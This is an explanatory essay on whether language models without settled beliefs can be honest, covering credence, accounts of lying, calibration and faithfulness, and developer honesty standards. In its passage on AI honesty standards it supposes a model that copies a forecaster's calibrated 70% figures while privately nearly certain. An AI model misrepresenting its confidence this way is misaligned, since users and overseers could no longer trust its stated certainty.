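# Honesty as matching words to confidence in language models without settled beliefs

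## What are belief, credence and honesty, and why might a language model lack settled beliefs?

Philosophers usually define an honest speaker as one who says what she believes, and a liar as one who says what she believes to be false. These definitions are hard to apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because it is unclear whether they have settled, yes-or-no beliefs. One proposal is that a model with degrees of confidence could count as honest when its words express that confidence, such as "certainly" when it is nearly certain, "probably" when it leans one way, and "I don't know" when it leans neither way. Whether this works depends largely on whether a model has a definite degree of confidence to express.

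Suppose someone shows a language model a short text and asks whether the label "complaint" fits it. The model says yes, with 95% confidence. In a new conversation, the person shows it the same text and asks whether it is true that the label does not fit. The model again says yes, with 95% confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 480 pairs of questions like these, asking for a probability each time. In 47 pairs the model's answers favoured both the claim and its negation, in 10 they favoured neither, and in the other 423 they favoured only one, as they should. But the model seldom sounded unsure, since 0.95 and 0.05 made up 70.1% of all the probabilities it gave.

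Under the usual definition, the first answer about the complaint was honest if the model believes that the label fits, and the second was honest if it believes that the label does not fit. If the model has no belief on the matter, the definition does not determine which answer was honest, because neither answer reports or hides a belief. The model's stated confidence does not settle the question either, because it is also contradictory.

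A listener would still take each answer as a report of what the model thinks. Zheng, Cao and colleagues explain in *Assertion and Belief* (2026) that to assert something is to represent oneself as believing it or having grounds for it. This is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although it could easily be true. The researchers gave sentences like this one to 12 language models, which mostly recognised the absurdity. However, the models' written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule about such sentences, not working out what a speaker would have to believe. Philosophers still dispute whether a model can assert anything.

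### Belief and credence

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) describes belief as the attitude of regarding something as true. *Outright belief* is this attitude without degrees, so a person either believes a claim or does not. A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true).

Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* shows why philosophers want both belief and credence. A physicist believes that fusion power can be made to work and that her car's brakes work. She bets her life on the brakes every morning but would not bet it on fusion. We need credences to describe this difference in confidence, because saying only that she believes both claims leaves it out.

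The best-known account of how belief and credence relate is the Lockean thesis, named after the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. It holds that to believe a claim is to have a credence in it above some threshold. The threshold is hard to specify. A threshold of 1 is too strict, because people reasonably believe many things they are not certain of. A threshold of 0.5 or lower would count people as believing things they think are no more likely to be true than false. Titelbaum suggests that the right level may be vague or vary with context.

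Any threshold for belief short of certainty also leads to contradictory beliefs in a large enough lottery. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, a sensible person has a credence of 0.999999 that each ticket will lose. If the threshold is 0.99, she believes of each ticket that it will lose, while also believing that one of them will win. Her credences are still consistent, because she gives each ticket a one-in-a-million chance of winning and those chances add up to 1.

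The Lockean thesis makes it hard to hold that a model has credences but no outright beliefs, since a model with a credence of 0.99 that Paris is in France would thereby believe it. Anyone who says that models have credences but not beliefs has to explain what belief requires beyond high credence.

Perhaps it needs nothing, because there was never a separate thing to have. Schwarz, in the blog post *Beliefs, degrees of belief, and earthquakes*, compares beliefs with earthquakes. Earthquakes vary in strength, and we also have the plain word "earthquake", but nobody concludes that there are graded earthquakes and, alongside them, ungraded ones. He does see one use for an ungraded notion: we can say that someone believes a claim if she is disposed to assent to it sincerely. By that test the model in the complaint example is in a bad way, since its assent flips with the wording. (The test also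 leans on the word "sincerely", which is close to the thing that a theory of honesty is supposed to explain.)

Belief may also require stability. The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb holds that the probability of a believed claim should stay above the threshold when the believer supposes that another claim they do not reject is true. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, scored this stability in 12 language models. They used a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. For each claim the probe marked as believed, they computed the share of other unrejected claims that, when supposed true, left its probability above the threshold. The typical share was 0.88 for claims about the locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words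 and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A claim's probability accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability.

A model can be confident of a claim without being settled on it, and it may be much more settled about geography than about medicine. It is also unclear how well probes detect what a model believes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) built probes of a different design that classified scientific statements correctly about 82% of the time but did worse than chance on negated versions of such statements.

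### Hidden beliefs and missing ones

A belief or credence is *determinate* when there is a fact about what it is, however hard that fact is to discover. The number of coins in a sealed jar is determinate in this sense, but the number of grains at which a pile of sand becomes a heap is not. When nobody can say what a model believes, the model may have a determinate belief that nobody has discovered, or there may be no fact about what it believes.

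People's attitudes are not always determinate either. Titelbaum remarks that he might be more confident that a party will lose the next election than that it will win, without there being any fact about exactly how much more confident he is. (Some philosophers represent such a state with a range of numbers, an imprecise credence.)

Whether a model's beliefs are hidden or indeterminate matters a great deal for honesty. A model with determinate but hidden beliefs can lie, and the difficulty is detecting it. Better instruments would not help if the model has no determinate belief, because there is then nothing for its words to match or misstate.

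From outside, it is hard to tell a model that lacks settled beliefs from one whose beliefs we can't identify. Levinstein and Herrmann list several obstacles to finding out what a model believes. Asking it is not enough, because it can produce a reasonable reply without consulting any inner record of its beliefs. We can infer what a person thinks of the stock market from where she puts her savings, but a model's behaviour consists only of text. And every word in a question can influence the answer, so no wording is neutral. These obstacles would exist even if the model had definite beliefs, so they make us unsure what it believes without showing that it believes nothing.

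### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Levinstein and Herrmann use the example "Mike Trout plays for the", about an American baseball player. The model splits this phrase into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. It then passes the lists through many layers of calculation, which update each token's list with information from the tokens before it. Finally, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. "Angels", the name of Trout's team, should get a high probability. The computer picks a token according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

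A setting called *temperature* sharpens or flattens the distribution. The network gives each token i a score z_i, and the token's probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. Say that at T = 1 "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "No" has 0.3. At T = 0.5 "Yes" rises to about 0.84, and at T = 2 it falls to about 0.60. As T approaches 0 the answer is "Yes" every time. The network is the same throughout, and so is the question.

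Developers train such a model in two broad stages. In pre-training they adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. In *post-training* they adjust it further so that it follows instructions and answers questions, often by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind they rate highly.

Researchers mainly use three measures of a model's confidence. *Stated confidence* is the probability or level of certainty that the model gives, in words or figures, when asked. *Token-level probability* is the probability that the model's output distribution assigns to an answer token such as "Yes". *Sampled frequency* is the share of repeated runs on a question that produce the same answer. An *elicitation method* is any procedure for getting a confidence figure from a model.

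For a one-word answer at temperature 1, sampled frequency approaches the token-level probability as the number of runs grows. The two can differ when the model reasons in writing before answering, because different runs may reach different conclusions. Stated confidence can differ from both. The model in *Beyond Calibration* tended to answer yes to both a claim and its negation when it stated a probability. When measured by the probability of its first answer token, it answered no to both in 196 of the 480 pairs and yes to both in only 4.

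### Why a model's beliefs might not be settled

One reason to doubt that language models have settled beliefs is that their answers change with the wording of a question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took factual and mathematical questions from four standard test sets, wrote several paraphrases of each, and discarded any that failed an automatic check that the meaning was unchanged. Human annotators agreed in 92–98% of cases that the remaining pairs had exactly the same meaning. They also turned off random sampling so that only the wording could affect the answers.

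GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, correctly answered 38.3% of one set of short factual questions in their original wording. Its score was almost the same, 38.4%, when each question was scored by the most common result across all its wordings. But on 29.7% of the questions, GPT-4.1's grade differed between wordings. The highest such rate among the 13 models was 47%.

Those figures need careful interpretation. The grades for factual questions were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so some of the conflicts are between an answer and a refusal to answer, which is very different from affirming and denying the same claim. The highest rates came from small models, while larger models and models that reasoned before answering were more consistent. All 13 models are also old by now.

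Newer models still have this problem to some extent. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested whether 29 models could judge if one statement follows from another, and varied the form of the question. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored at least 60 points lower when the question began "does it not follow that" than with other negative phrasings. That phrase can confuse people too, because in ordinary English it often invites the answer "yes, it does follow". The drop may be due as much to misreading the question as to any wavering about the logic.

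Faghih and colleagues found that when models failed a question, they often answered at least one rewording of it correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that the model contains the knowledge but retrieves it unreliably. With several tries at each question, though, some of the correct answers will be due to luck.

An experiment in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) favours the other reading, at least for one kind of case. The researchers stopped models partway through their written reasoning and added a short prompt demanding an immediate answer. They tried two different prompts at each stopping point, so the reasoning so far was identical and only the prompt differed. The two prompts produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, but only 16% of the time in the final third. Across 46,360 comparisons, the two prompts led to correct answers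 almost equally often, so neither was simply worse at drawing out the model's answer.

If the model had already held a view, even a mistaken one, both prompts should have elicited it. It seems more likely that the early prompts made the model give an answer before it had reached one, as happens when someone interrupts a person in the middle of a long sum. The result suggests that on some questions a model has no answer until it has finished working, but not that it still lacks one afterwards.

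The other reason for doubt is that belief aims at truth, and a model's internal states may not. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Are Language Models Rational?*. If I falsely believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, my belief is defective because it is false, but merely imagining it would not be defective for that reason. In a model that has only been pre-trained, internal states have the function of helping to predict how text continues. A state that misrepresents the world but predicts the text well fulfils that function, so truth is not the standard for its success. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a state is not a belief, even if the model has built up a detailed picture of the world to improve its predictions.

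Hofweber and colleagues do not extend the conclusion to every model. Post-training can reward truthful answers, and internal states that developers select for producing such answers may come to have truth as part of their function. Connecting a model to a camera or training it on text chosen for its truth might have a similar effect. Hofweber and colleagues concede that this argument has a weakness, because human raters reward what they believe is true and are sometimes wrong.

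One might also object to the first half of the argument. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that tracking the truth is often a system's best way to achieve some other goal. Humans evolved through selection for survival and reproduction, and we do not usually infer from this that they have no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues would answer that usefulness for prediction is still a different standard from truth. The dispute is about what gives an internal state its purpose, which experiments on a model's outputs will not resolve.

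The chatbots that people use have all been through post-training, so the argument does not show that they lack beliefs. But it does raise a problem for anyone who hopes to speak of a model's confidence instead of its beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence by how probable it is to assent rather than dissent, and they treat credence as the strength of a belief. If a model's states are not subject to a standard of truth, it is hard to see how they could be either beliefs or degrees of confidence. The argument also affects how to interpret the complaint example. Text from the internet contradicts itself constantly, so a model that had learned it faithfully might well favour both a claim and its negation. After post-training for truthfulness, such a contradiction is a fault, but an observer cannot easily tell whether it comes from a failure of reasoning or is left over from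 pre-training.

### Accuracy, calibration, discrimination and faithfulness

Four measures of a model's performance are easy to confuse, and only one of them is close to honesty. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and says "60% sure" every time. Its *accuracy*, the share of answers that are right, is 60%. Its *calibration*, the match between its confidence and how often it is right, is perfect, because 60% of the answers it gives at 60% confidence are right. But it has no *discrimination*, which is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

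A different model also gets 60 right. It labels 50 of its answers "90% sure", and 45 of those are right. It labels the other 50 "30% sure", and 15 of those are right. Accuracy is the same and calibration is still perfect, but now a user knows which answers to check. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that labels every answer "60% sure" scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the other scores about 0.81.

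Real models have scores in the same range. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found most scores between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with a score of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To cut its error rate to 5% by not answering when unsure, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

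*Faithfulness* is agreement between the confidence a model expresses and the confidence researchers measure in it, whether or not the answer is true. Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia in 95 out of 100 runs and says it is almost certain. The answer is wrong (the capital is Canberra), but the words are faithful. Yona and colleagues call this kind of error an honest mistake. If the model instead answers "Canberra, without a doubt", but says Canberra in only 55 out of 100 runs and Sydney in the other 45, the answer is right but the words are unfaithful because they overstate the model's measured confidence.

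Calibration does not guarantee faithfulness either. The model that said "60% sure" a hundred times could have given some of those answers in nearly every run and others in barely a third of runs, even though it stated the same confidence in all of them.

If honesty means expressing the confidence one has, then faithfulness is the relevant measure. But faithfulness compares a model's words with a number, and someone has to choose how to elicit that number. A model that says it is "95% sure" but gives the same answer in only 60 of 100 runs is unfaithful when confidence is measured by sampled frequency, but it is dishonest only if its confidence consists in that frequency.

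## What would honesty require of a speaker who is only more or less confident?

Even if we know a speaker's credences exactly, it is not obvious what she must say to be honest. Philosophers have mostly approached the problem by asking when such a speaker lies. Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, traces the classic definition to Augustine, on which a person lies when she states something she believes to be false and intends her listener to believe it. Many philosophers now leave out the intention to deceive and define lying as asserting something one believes to be false. They do so because a student caught cheating still seems to lie if he denies it to a headmaster he has no hope of fooling.

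The belief condition separates lying from misleading. Persecutors hunting Saint Athanasius met him on the Nile, didn't recognise him, and asked whether Athanasius was nearby. He replied that Athanasius was not far away. He deceived them, but he believed what he said, so on the usual view he did not lie.

The same condition gives a strange result when a speaker is only fairly confident that what she says is false. In Marsili's *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Kermit tells Elmo that there are chocolate cookies in the jar, although Kermit's credence in this is only 0.25. He does not believe outright that there are none, so by the traditional definition he has not lied. Yet he has told his friend something he thinks is three times as likely to be false as true.

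### Where lying begins

The philosopher Thomas Carson suggested two ways to cover cases like Kermit's. One is to say that a liar believes her claim is false or probably false. This covers Kermit but misses cases where the speaker is less sure that her claim is false. In Marsili's example, Erwin asks Niels whether his cat is dead. Niels has a credence of 0.6 that it is, but says no to spare Erwin's feelings. If "probably" requires a credence of about 0.75, Niels does not think his answer is probably false, though he leans towards thinking it false.

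Carson's other suggestion, that a liar need only fail to believe what she says, covers too much. A politician who has no idea what "LGBT" stands for might tell a journalist that LGBT rights are central to his party. He neither believes nor disbelieves this, because he has never considered whether it is true. Following Harry Frankfurt, philosophers call this bullshit and usually distinguish it from lying. Carson's condition would also make a liar of anyone who flatly states what she thinks is probably true.

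Marsili's own condition falls between these two. A speaker lies by asserting something they are more confident is false than true, meaning their credence in it is below 0.5. By this condition, Kermit and Niels both lie, and the politician does not. Marsili is wary of treating 0.5 as an exact border, since nobody notices the difference between credences of 0.49 and 0.51, and he allows for borderline cases near it.

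### Whether the listener ends up worse off

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, argues that philosophers should look at how the speaker expects to affect her listener. He compares the belief condition to a law that defines theft as taking property worth at least $100. Someone who takes $40 has done the same kind of thing on a smaller scale, so the definition seems wrong to exclude her. Krauss thinks Marsili's condition also excludes cases that belong with lying. Suppose a speaker has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and her listener has a credence of 0.5. She asserts the claim flatly, he trusts her, and his credence rises to 0.8. She expected to make him far too confident, but under Marsili's condition she has not lied.

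Krauss therefore proposes the *worse-off requirement*, which says that a speaker lies only if she expects that her listener, if he trusts her on the matter at all, will end up with a less accurate credence than before. She has to judge accuracy by her own estimate, since she may be unsure of the truth.

Krauss does not commit himself to a particular measure of accuracy, but a common one, squared error, shows how the requirement works. Let the speaker's credence be c and the listener's be x. If the claim is true, the listener's squared error is (1 − x)², and if it is false, it is x². The error that the speaker expects him to have is

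c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x² = (x − c)² + c(1 − c)

The last term is the same whatever the listener thinks. If her words move him from a credence of a to a credence of b, the expected damage is therefore

D = (b − c)² − (a − c)²

and he is worse off whenever he ends up further from her own credence. The speaker at 0.51 does damage of about 0.08. If Kermit moves Elmo from 0.4 to complete certainty about the cookies, he does damage of 0.54.

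Krauss's worse-off requirement makes whether a speaker lies depend on how confident the listener already is. Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, describes a speaker who is certain that a claim is true and denies it to someone already certain that it is false. The listener's credence cannot get any worse, so the requirement implies that the speaker has not lied. If the listener had been only 90% sure that the claim was false, and the denial had made him slightly surer, she could have been lying, even though she would have said the same thing with the same certainty that the claim was true.

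Benton also points out that a truthful speaker can do damage. Suppose that she and her listener both have a credence of 0.8 in a claim. She asserts it, and his credence rises. Judged by her own credence, he is now too confident. If his credence rises to 1, the damage is 0.04. A liar does slightly less damage if she is certain of a claim, denies it, and lowers her listener's credence in it from 0.10 to 0.08. If expected damage is what makes lying wrong, the truthful speaker is at least as much to blame as the liar.

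Krauss discusses a case in which a speaker has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and her listener has a credence of 0.9. She tells him that the claim is false, knowing that his evidence will keep his credence from falling much below 0.6. Her words bring his credence closer to hers, so by Krauss's requirement she has not lied, even though she denied a claim she thought was probably true. Krauss considers this an acceptable drawback.

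Marsili replies that Krauss conflates two wrongs, insincerity and deception. He treats insincerity as breaking a rule that speakers should be sincere, and asserting something you are certain is false is a worse breach than asserting something you think is slightly more likely false than true. Deception depends on what the speaker expects her listener to believe as a result. Most lies involve both wrongs, and expected damage is a reasonable rough measure of the deception. Marsili regards the speaker at 0.51 as a borderline case from which little follows.

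If honesty means expressing the confidence one has, insincerity is the relevant wrong, because it depends only on the speaker's words and state of mind. Krauss's test is still useful for judging how much harm a mismatch does, and the harm may not be proportional to the mismatch. *Lying more or less* uses computer simulations to support the hypothesis that partial lies do more damage in the long run than outright ones. In the simulations, an agent tries to work out how biased a coin is while a liar gives it misleading predictions about the tosses.

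### The threshold norm and the matching norm

In *Gradual Lies*, a 2026 conference abstract, Jung proposes that lying itself comes in degrees. The degree of a lie is the difference between how strongly the speaker asserts something and how strongly she believes it. Phrases such as "I swear" strengthen an assertion, and phrases such as "I think" weaken it. If a flat assertion has a strength of 1, Kermit's lie has a degree of 0.75.

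On this proposal, a person who flatly asserts something with a credence of 0.95 tells a lie of degree 0.05, and it seems odd to call that a lie. Marsili's *Lying and Certainty* avoids this problem by treating sincerity as a matter of degree and counting an assertion as a lie only if it is insincere enough. Jung also objects that Krauss cannot count bald-faced lies, such as the cheating student's, as lies, since they fool nobody. But Krauss's requirement concerns what would happen *if* the listener trusted the speaker, and he worded it that way partly to cover such lies. Benton's example of the listener who is already certain is harder for Krauss to answer.

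These accounts of lying suggest two different rules for an honest speaker. Write c for her credence in a claim.

- **Threshold norm:** she may assert the claim only if c is greater than some level t.
- **Matching norm:** the confidence e that her words express should equal c.

With t at 0.5, the threshold norm forbids everything that Marsili counts as a lie, along with assertions made with confidence of exactly 0.5. A higher t also forbids some assertions that nobody would call lies, such as a flat prediction of rain by someone who is 70% sure of it. The matching norm comes from Marsili's description of insincerity as a significant discrepancy between the speaker's degree of belief and the degree her sentence expresses. His description doesn't count insignificant discrepancies as insincere, but the norm as stated requires an exact match.

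The threshold norm must be extended to cover hedged sentences. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1*, Greco suggests that different sentences have different rules. "More likely than not" might require a credence above 0.5, "very probably" a higher one, and "with at least 99% probability" a credence of 0.99. These thresholds only stop a speaker from claiming too much. Someone with a credence of 0.99 could say "more likely than not" every time without breaking any of the rules, but the matching norm would count this as a fault.

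The table applies both norms and Krauss's test to three credences, under the following assumptions. A flat assertion expresses a confidence of 1 and requires a credence above 0.9. "Probably" expresses a confidence of 0.75 (the figure Marsili uses for illustration) and requires a credence above 0.5. For Krauss's test, the listener starts at 0.5 and adopts whatever confidence the speaker expresses.

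| Credence | Sentence | Threshold norm | Matching norm | Krauss's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | "It is so" | forbidden | overstated by 0.75 | worse off (0.50) |
| 0.25 | "Probably" | forbidden | overstated by 0.50 | worse off (0.19) |
| 0.6 | "It is so" | forbidden | overstated by 0.40 | worse off (0.15) |
| 0.6 | "Probably" | allowed | overstated by 0.15 | worse off (0.01) |
| 0.95 | "It is so" | allowed | overstated by 0.05 | better off (0.20) |
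| 0.95 | "Probably" | allowed | understated by 0.20 | better off (0.16) |

None of the six sentences satisfies the matching norm exactly. A speaker could satisfy it by giving a figure such as "60%", but ordinary words cover a range of confidence, and few people would object to "probably" from someone whose confidence is 0.6. When speakers use words instead of figures, the norm has to either allow some mismatch or assign each expression a range of credences.

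The clearest disagreement is about the speaker who is 95% confident and says "probably". She has obeyed the threshold norm, and her listener is better off than if she had said nothing, but by the matching norm she has misrepresented her confidence. She would also fail Krauss's test if her listener had started out nearly as confident as she is, because "probably" would then have lowered his credence and moved it further from hers. For example, a patient who is 90% sure that a treatment will help could become less sure when his doctor, who is 95% sure, says it will "probably" help.

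People find overstating confidence more insincere than understating it. In Marsili's example, a politician called George has a credence of 0.75 that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. He could say "certainly", which expresses a credence of 1, or "perhaps", which expresses 0.5. Both are off by 0.25, but "certainly" seems much more insincere. Marsili explains that "certainly" also commits George more strongly to the claim, so misusing it breaks a stronger commitment than misusing "perhaps", which commits him to very little.

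A sufficiently weak sentence may not be an assertion. If Pablo is certain that it is dry in Madrid and says "Maybe it is raining in Madrid", Marsili would call him misleading but not a liar, since he has only raised a possibility. If Pablo instead has no idea about the weather and says that it is definitely raining, he is bluffing, and Marsili would not call that a lie either. Neither insincerity nor commitment can make up for a lack of the other. Both remarks violate the matching norm, so the norm covers much dishonest speech that is not lying.

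### The case for knowledge

Many philosophers think that whether a speaker should assert a claim depends on something other than their credence in it. Timothy Williamson defends the knowledge rule of assertion, which says that one must assert a claim only if one knows it. To know a claim, one must believe it outright, and it must be true. Under this rule, a speaker who has high credence in a claim but doesn't know it should not assert it.

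Lotteries are the standard evidence that someone can be highly confident of something without believing it. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, describes Lottie, who has one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She knows that her ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing and bets accordingly, but she cautiously forms no belief about whether it will lose. Her ticket then wins. Williamson argues that Lottie was not mistaken about anything. She would have been mistaken if she had believed the ticket would lose, so she did not believe it, even though her credence was 0.9999.

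According to Williamson, even a credence of 1 does not guarantee belief. Indira knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The probability of at least one tails is 1, yet an endless run of heads is still possible, and she can hold back from believing that tails will come up. Williamson takes outright belief in a claim to involve being disposed to rely on it when deciding what to do. Lottie relies on the claim that her ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing, not on the claim that it will lose. If he is right, no threshold of credence, even 1, captures what the knowledge rule requires.

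The way people challenge assertions also supports the knowledge rule. People can nearly always answer an assertion with "How do you know?", even though the speaker never claimed to know anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* notes that if she then falls back to "I think so" or "Probably", listeners take her to be retreating from what she first said. A defender of credence can easily explain the retreat, since "probably" expresses less confidence, but will find it harder to explain why the challenge is about knowledge.

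In *Lying, Belief, and Knowledge*, Benton bases an account of lying on this rule. A liar asserts something she knows to be false, intending to present herself as knowing it or at least believing it. Kermit does not know that the jar is empty, so his statement is not a full lie. Benton calls it a *vicious* assertion, because Kermit makes it while believing that he does not know it to be true. Someone who never considers whether she knows is *negligent*, and someone who believes that she knows is *reasonable*, even if she is wrong.

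Benton's account has a problem if we use it as an account of honesty. Suppose I send you to a shop that I think is closed, telling you it is open, and it turns out to be open. I could not have known that it was closed, so on Benton's account I only tried to lie. Benton cites experiments suggesting that most people do require a lie to be false. But whether I was honest surely did not depend on whether the shop was open. This suggests a general reply to the knowledge view, that it may be right about when a speaker is entitled to assert something without settling when she is honest. An honest speaker can be wrong, and Benton's own classification allows that she may still have spoken reasonably.

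The claim that assertion requires knowledge is also open to dispute. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, collect ordinary remarks that sound proper even though the speakers have low credence in them. Liam thinks his friend John is 55% likely to bring Indian food to dinner, 25% likely to bring Chinese, and less likely to bring something else. Someone asks what John will bring, and Liam says, "He'll bring Indian." Similarly, a gala host with 98 acceptances says that 98 guests will come. If each guest independently has a 99% chance of coming, the chance that all of them will come is only 37%.

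Their most extreme example has the same credence as Kermit's. Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery, and 1,500 of her colleagues have one ticket each. Asked who she thinks will win, Jill says, "It'll be Claire." Jill's credence is 0.25, so by Marsili's condition she is lying, which seems absurd. (Mandelkern and Dorst admit that some people find her remark unacceptable, though for most of their case they do not need it.)

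The difference may be that Jill's listener knows nobody can be sure who will win, and so takes her to be naming the most likely winner. Elmo has no reason to take Kermit that way, because Kermit could easily have looked in the jar. The same unhedged sentence can therefore express different degrees of confidence in different conversations. The matching norm can allow for this, since it requires the speaker's credence to match what her words express in context. A threshold norm would need a level t that fell for guesses about lotteries and rose for warnings about medicines, so t could not be fixed.

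Defenders of the knowledge rule can say that Jill and Liam are making predictions, which have looser rules than assertions. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that these defenders then need another way to tell predictions from assertions, or the claim that assertion requires knowledge becomes true by definition. They also give examples about the past, such as a quiz show contestant who says she does not know when the Seven Years' War began and then, told to guess, says it started in 1760. Their own rule is that one should say what one believes, where believing something can require very little confidence. Because they still tie assertion to belief, a defender of credence can use their work mainly as criticism of the knowledge rule.

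Greco offers another way for an account based on credence to cover flat assertions. He argues that believing something outright means having a credence of 1 in it, because belief lets limited thinkers ignore most of the ways the world might be and divide their credence among the possibilities they still take seriously. Someone who flatly says that the bank is open on Saturdays is ignoring the possibility that it burned down last night. Lottie cannot ignore the possibility that her ticket will win, so she should say that it will "almost certainly" lose. On this view, a flat assertion expresses the highest credence on the same scale as "probably", so a single matching norm covers both. The obvious difficulty is Williamson's Indira, who has a credence of 1 without belief.

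### What "probably" commits a speaker to

The proposal that honesty could rest on credence instead of belief faces a further problem. Someone who says "There is a 70% chance of rain" may simply be making a claim about a chance. If so, she is honest only if she believes that the chance is 70%, so her honesty still requires an outright belief. Lottie was cautious, but she too had an outright belief about her ticket's chance of losing.

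Williamson distinguishes two uses of words like "probably" and "probable". In "Probably she is in Spain", "probably" can act like an aside that weakens the speaker's commitment to the claim. In "It is probable that she is in Spain", the speaker makes a firm statement about a probability. One sign of the difference is that "It is not probable that she is in Spain" is grammatical, but "It is not the case that probably she is in Spain" sounds wrong. Marsili relies on the first use when he measures sincerity, because otherwise a person who says "Certainly it is raining" when she is only fairly sure would be lying about her certainty.

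A defender of credence needs this use as well, in which "70% likely" expresses a credence of 0.7 in rain, as "ouch" expresses pain without reporting it. The speaker then needs no belief about her credence. But speakers also use figures to report how often something happens or what probability a forecast gives, and honesty in those cases still seems to require belief. A language model might use a figure in either way. It might say "The drug works in 70% of patients", which is a claim about patients, or "I'm 70% sure that this drug would work for you", which expresses confidence.

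Moss (2018) takes a position between the two camps, arguing that a credence can itself be knowledge. For example, a credence of 0.4 that it is raining can be knowledge in the same way that a full belief can. This allows a knowledge rule for hedged speech, under which a speaker should say "40% likely" only if her credence of 0.4 is knowledge. Greco suggests a similar rule in a footnote.

The matching norm requires a speaker's words to match his confidence, but it doesn't require that confidence to be well founded. A gambler whose hunch gives him a credence of 0.8 that his horse will win can say "80%" and satisfy the norm, though he has no good reason for the figure. He is honest about his state of mind, but his estimate is a poor guide to the race. Anyone who also wants speakers to have well-founded credences needs a separate, stricter rule.

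### Honesty standards for AI systems

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), at the AI company Anthropic, combined several of these requirements in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They wanted an honest assistant to give accurate information, be calibrated, and be honest about what it knows. Ideally, it would also be honest about its own internal state, as far as it had access to it. They did not think it was enough for the system to imitate the answers of a humble and honest expert. The requirement about internal states is close to the matching norm, whereas accuracy and calibration concern the world.

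*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system honest if it says only what it believes, and truthful if it avoids saying things that are false. The paper concentrates on truthfulness, partly because outsiders can check a statement against the facts more easily than against a machine's beliefs. This standard is attractive if models have no settled beliefs, because it does not depend on their state of mind. But it does not distinguish an honest mistake from a lie, or a sincere truth from a lucky one.

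A model can also be calibrated without being honest. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. Suppose a good forecaster gives ten claims a probability of 70%, and seven of them are true. A model that is nearly certain which seven are true could still copy the forecaster and give 70% for all ten. Its stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but all ten statements would break the matching norm. Lin, Hilton and Evans thought such misrepresentation unlikely in a model that stayed well calibrated across many kinds of question, but calibration scores alone could not confirm this.

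Companies that build chatbots have also written such standards. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence. The request for transparency implies a matching norm, since Claude would violate it by sounding less confident than it is as much as by sounding more confident. Anthropic also tells Claude that it should basically never lie, which is a rule about belief. A model with credences but no outright beliefs could follow the matching norm as written, but not the rule against lying.

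The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, was published in May 2024. It ranked the possible results of answering a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also recommended phrases such as "I think" when the model has a leading guess that could well be wrong, and "I don't know" when it has no leading guess. OpenAI has revised the document several times since.

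Attaching scores to a ranking like this produces thresholds. Suppose a confident right answer earns 2 points, a hedged right answer 1, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −4. A model with credence c in its best answer can expect 6c − 4 points from answering confidently and 2c − 1 from hedging. It does best to stay silent when c is below 0.5, hedge when c is between 0.5 and 0.75, and answer confidently when c is above 0.75. If a confident wrong answer loses 10 points, the model should answer confidently only when c is above 0.9.

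A model following these scores would speak the same way whether its credence was 0.76 or 0.99, so its words would reveal only which band its credence falls in. But a developer can compute the scores from the answers alone, by checking which were right and which were hedged. To enforce Anthropic's request for transparency about confidence, a developer would also need to know how confident the model was.

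## Which number in a language model could count as its credence?

A developer needs a number for a model's confidence to check whether its words match it, and several are available. A *bridge principle* states which measurable quantity in a model equals its credence in a claim. Keeling and Street (2024) examined the obvious candidates in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* and found a fault in each.

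"On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models" argues that researchers who talk about a model's confidence mean it literally, and that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences. It also argues that even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them.

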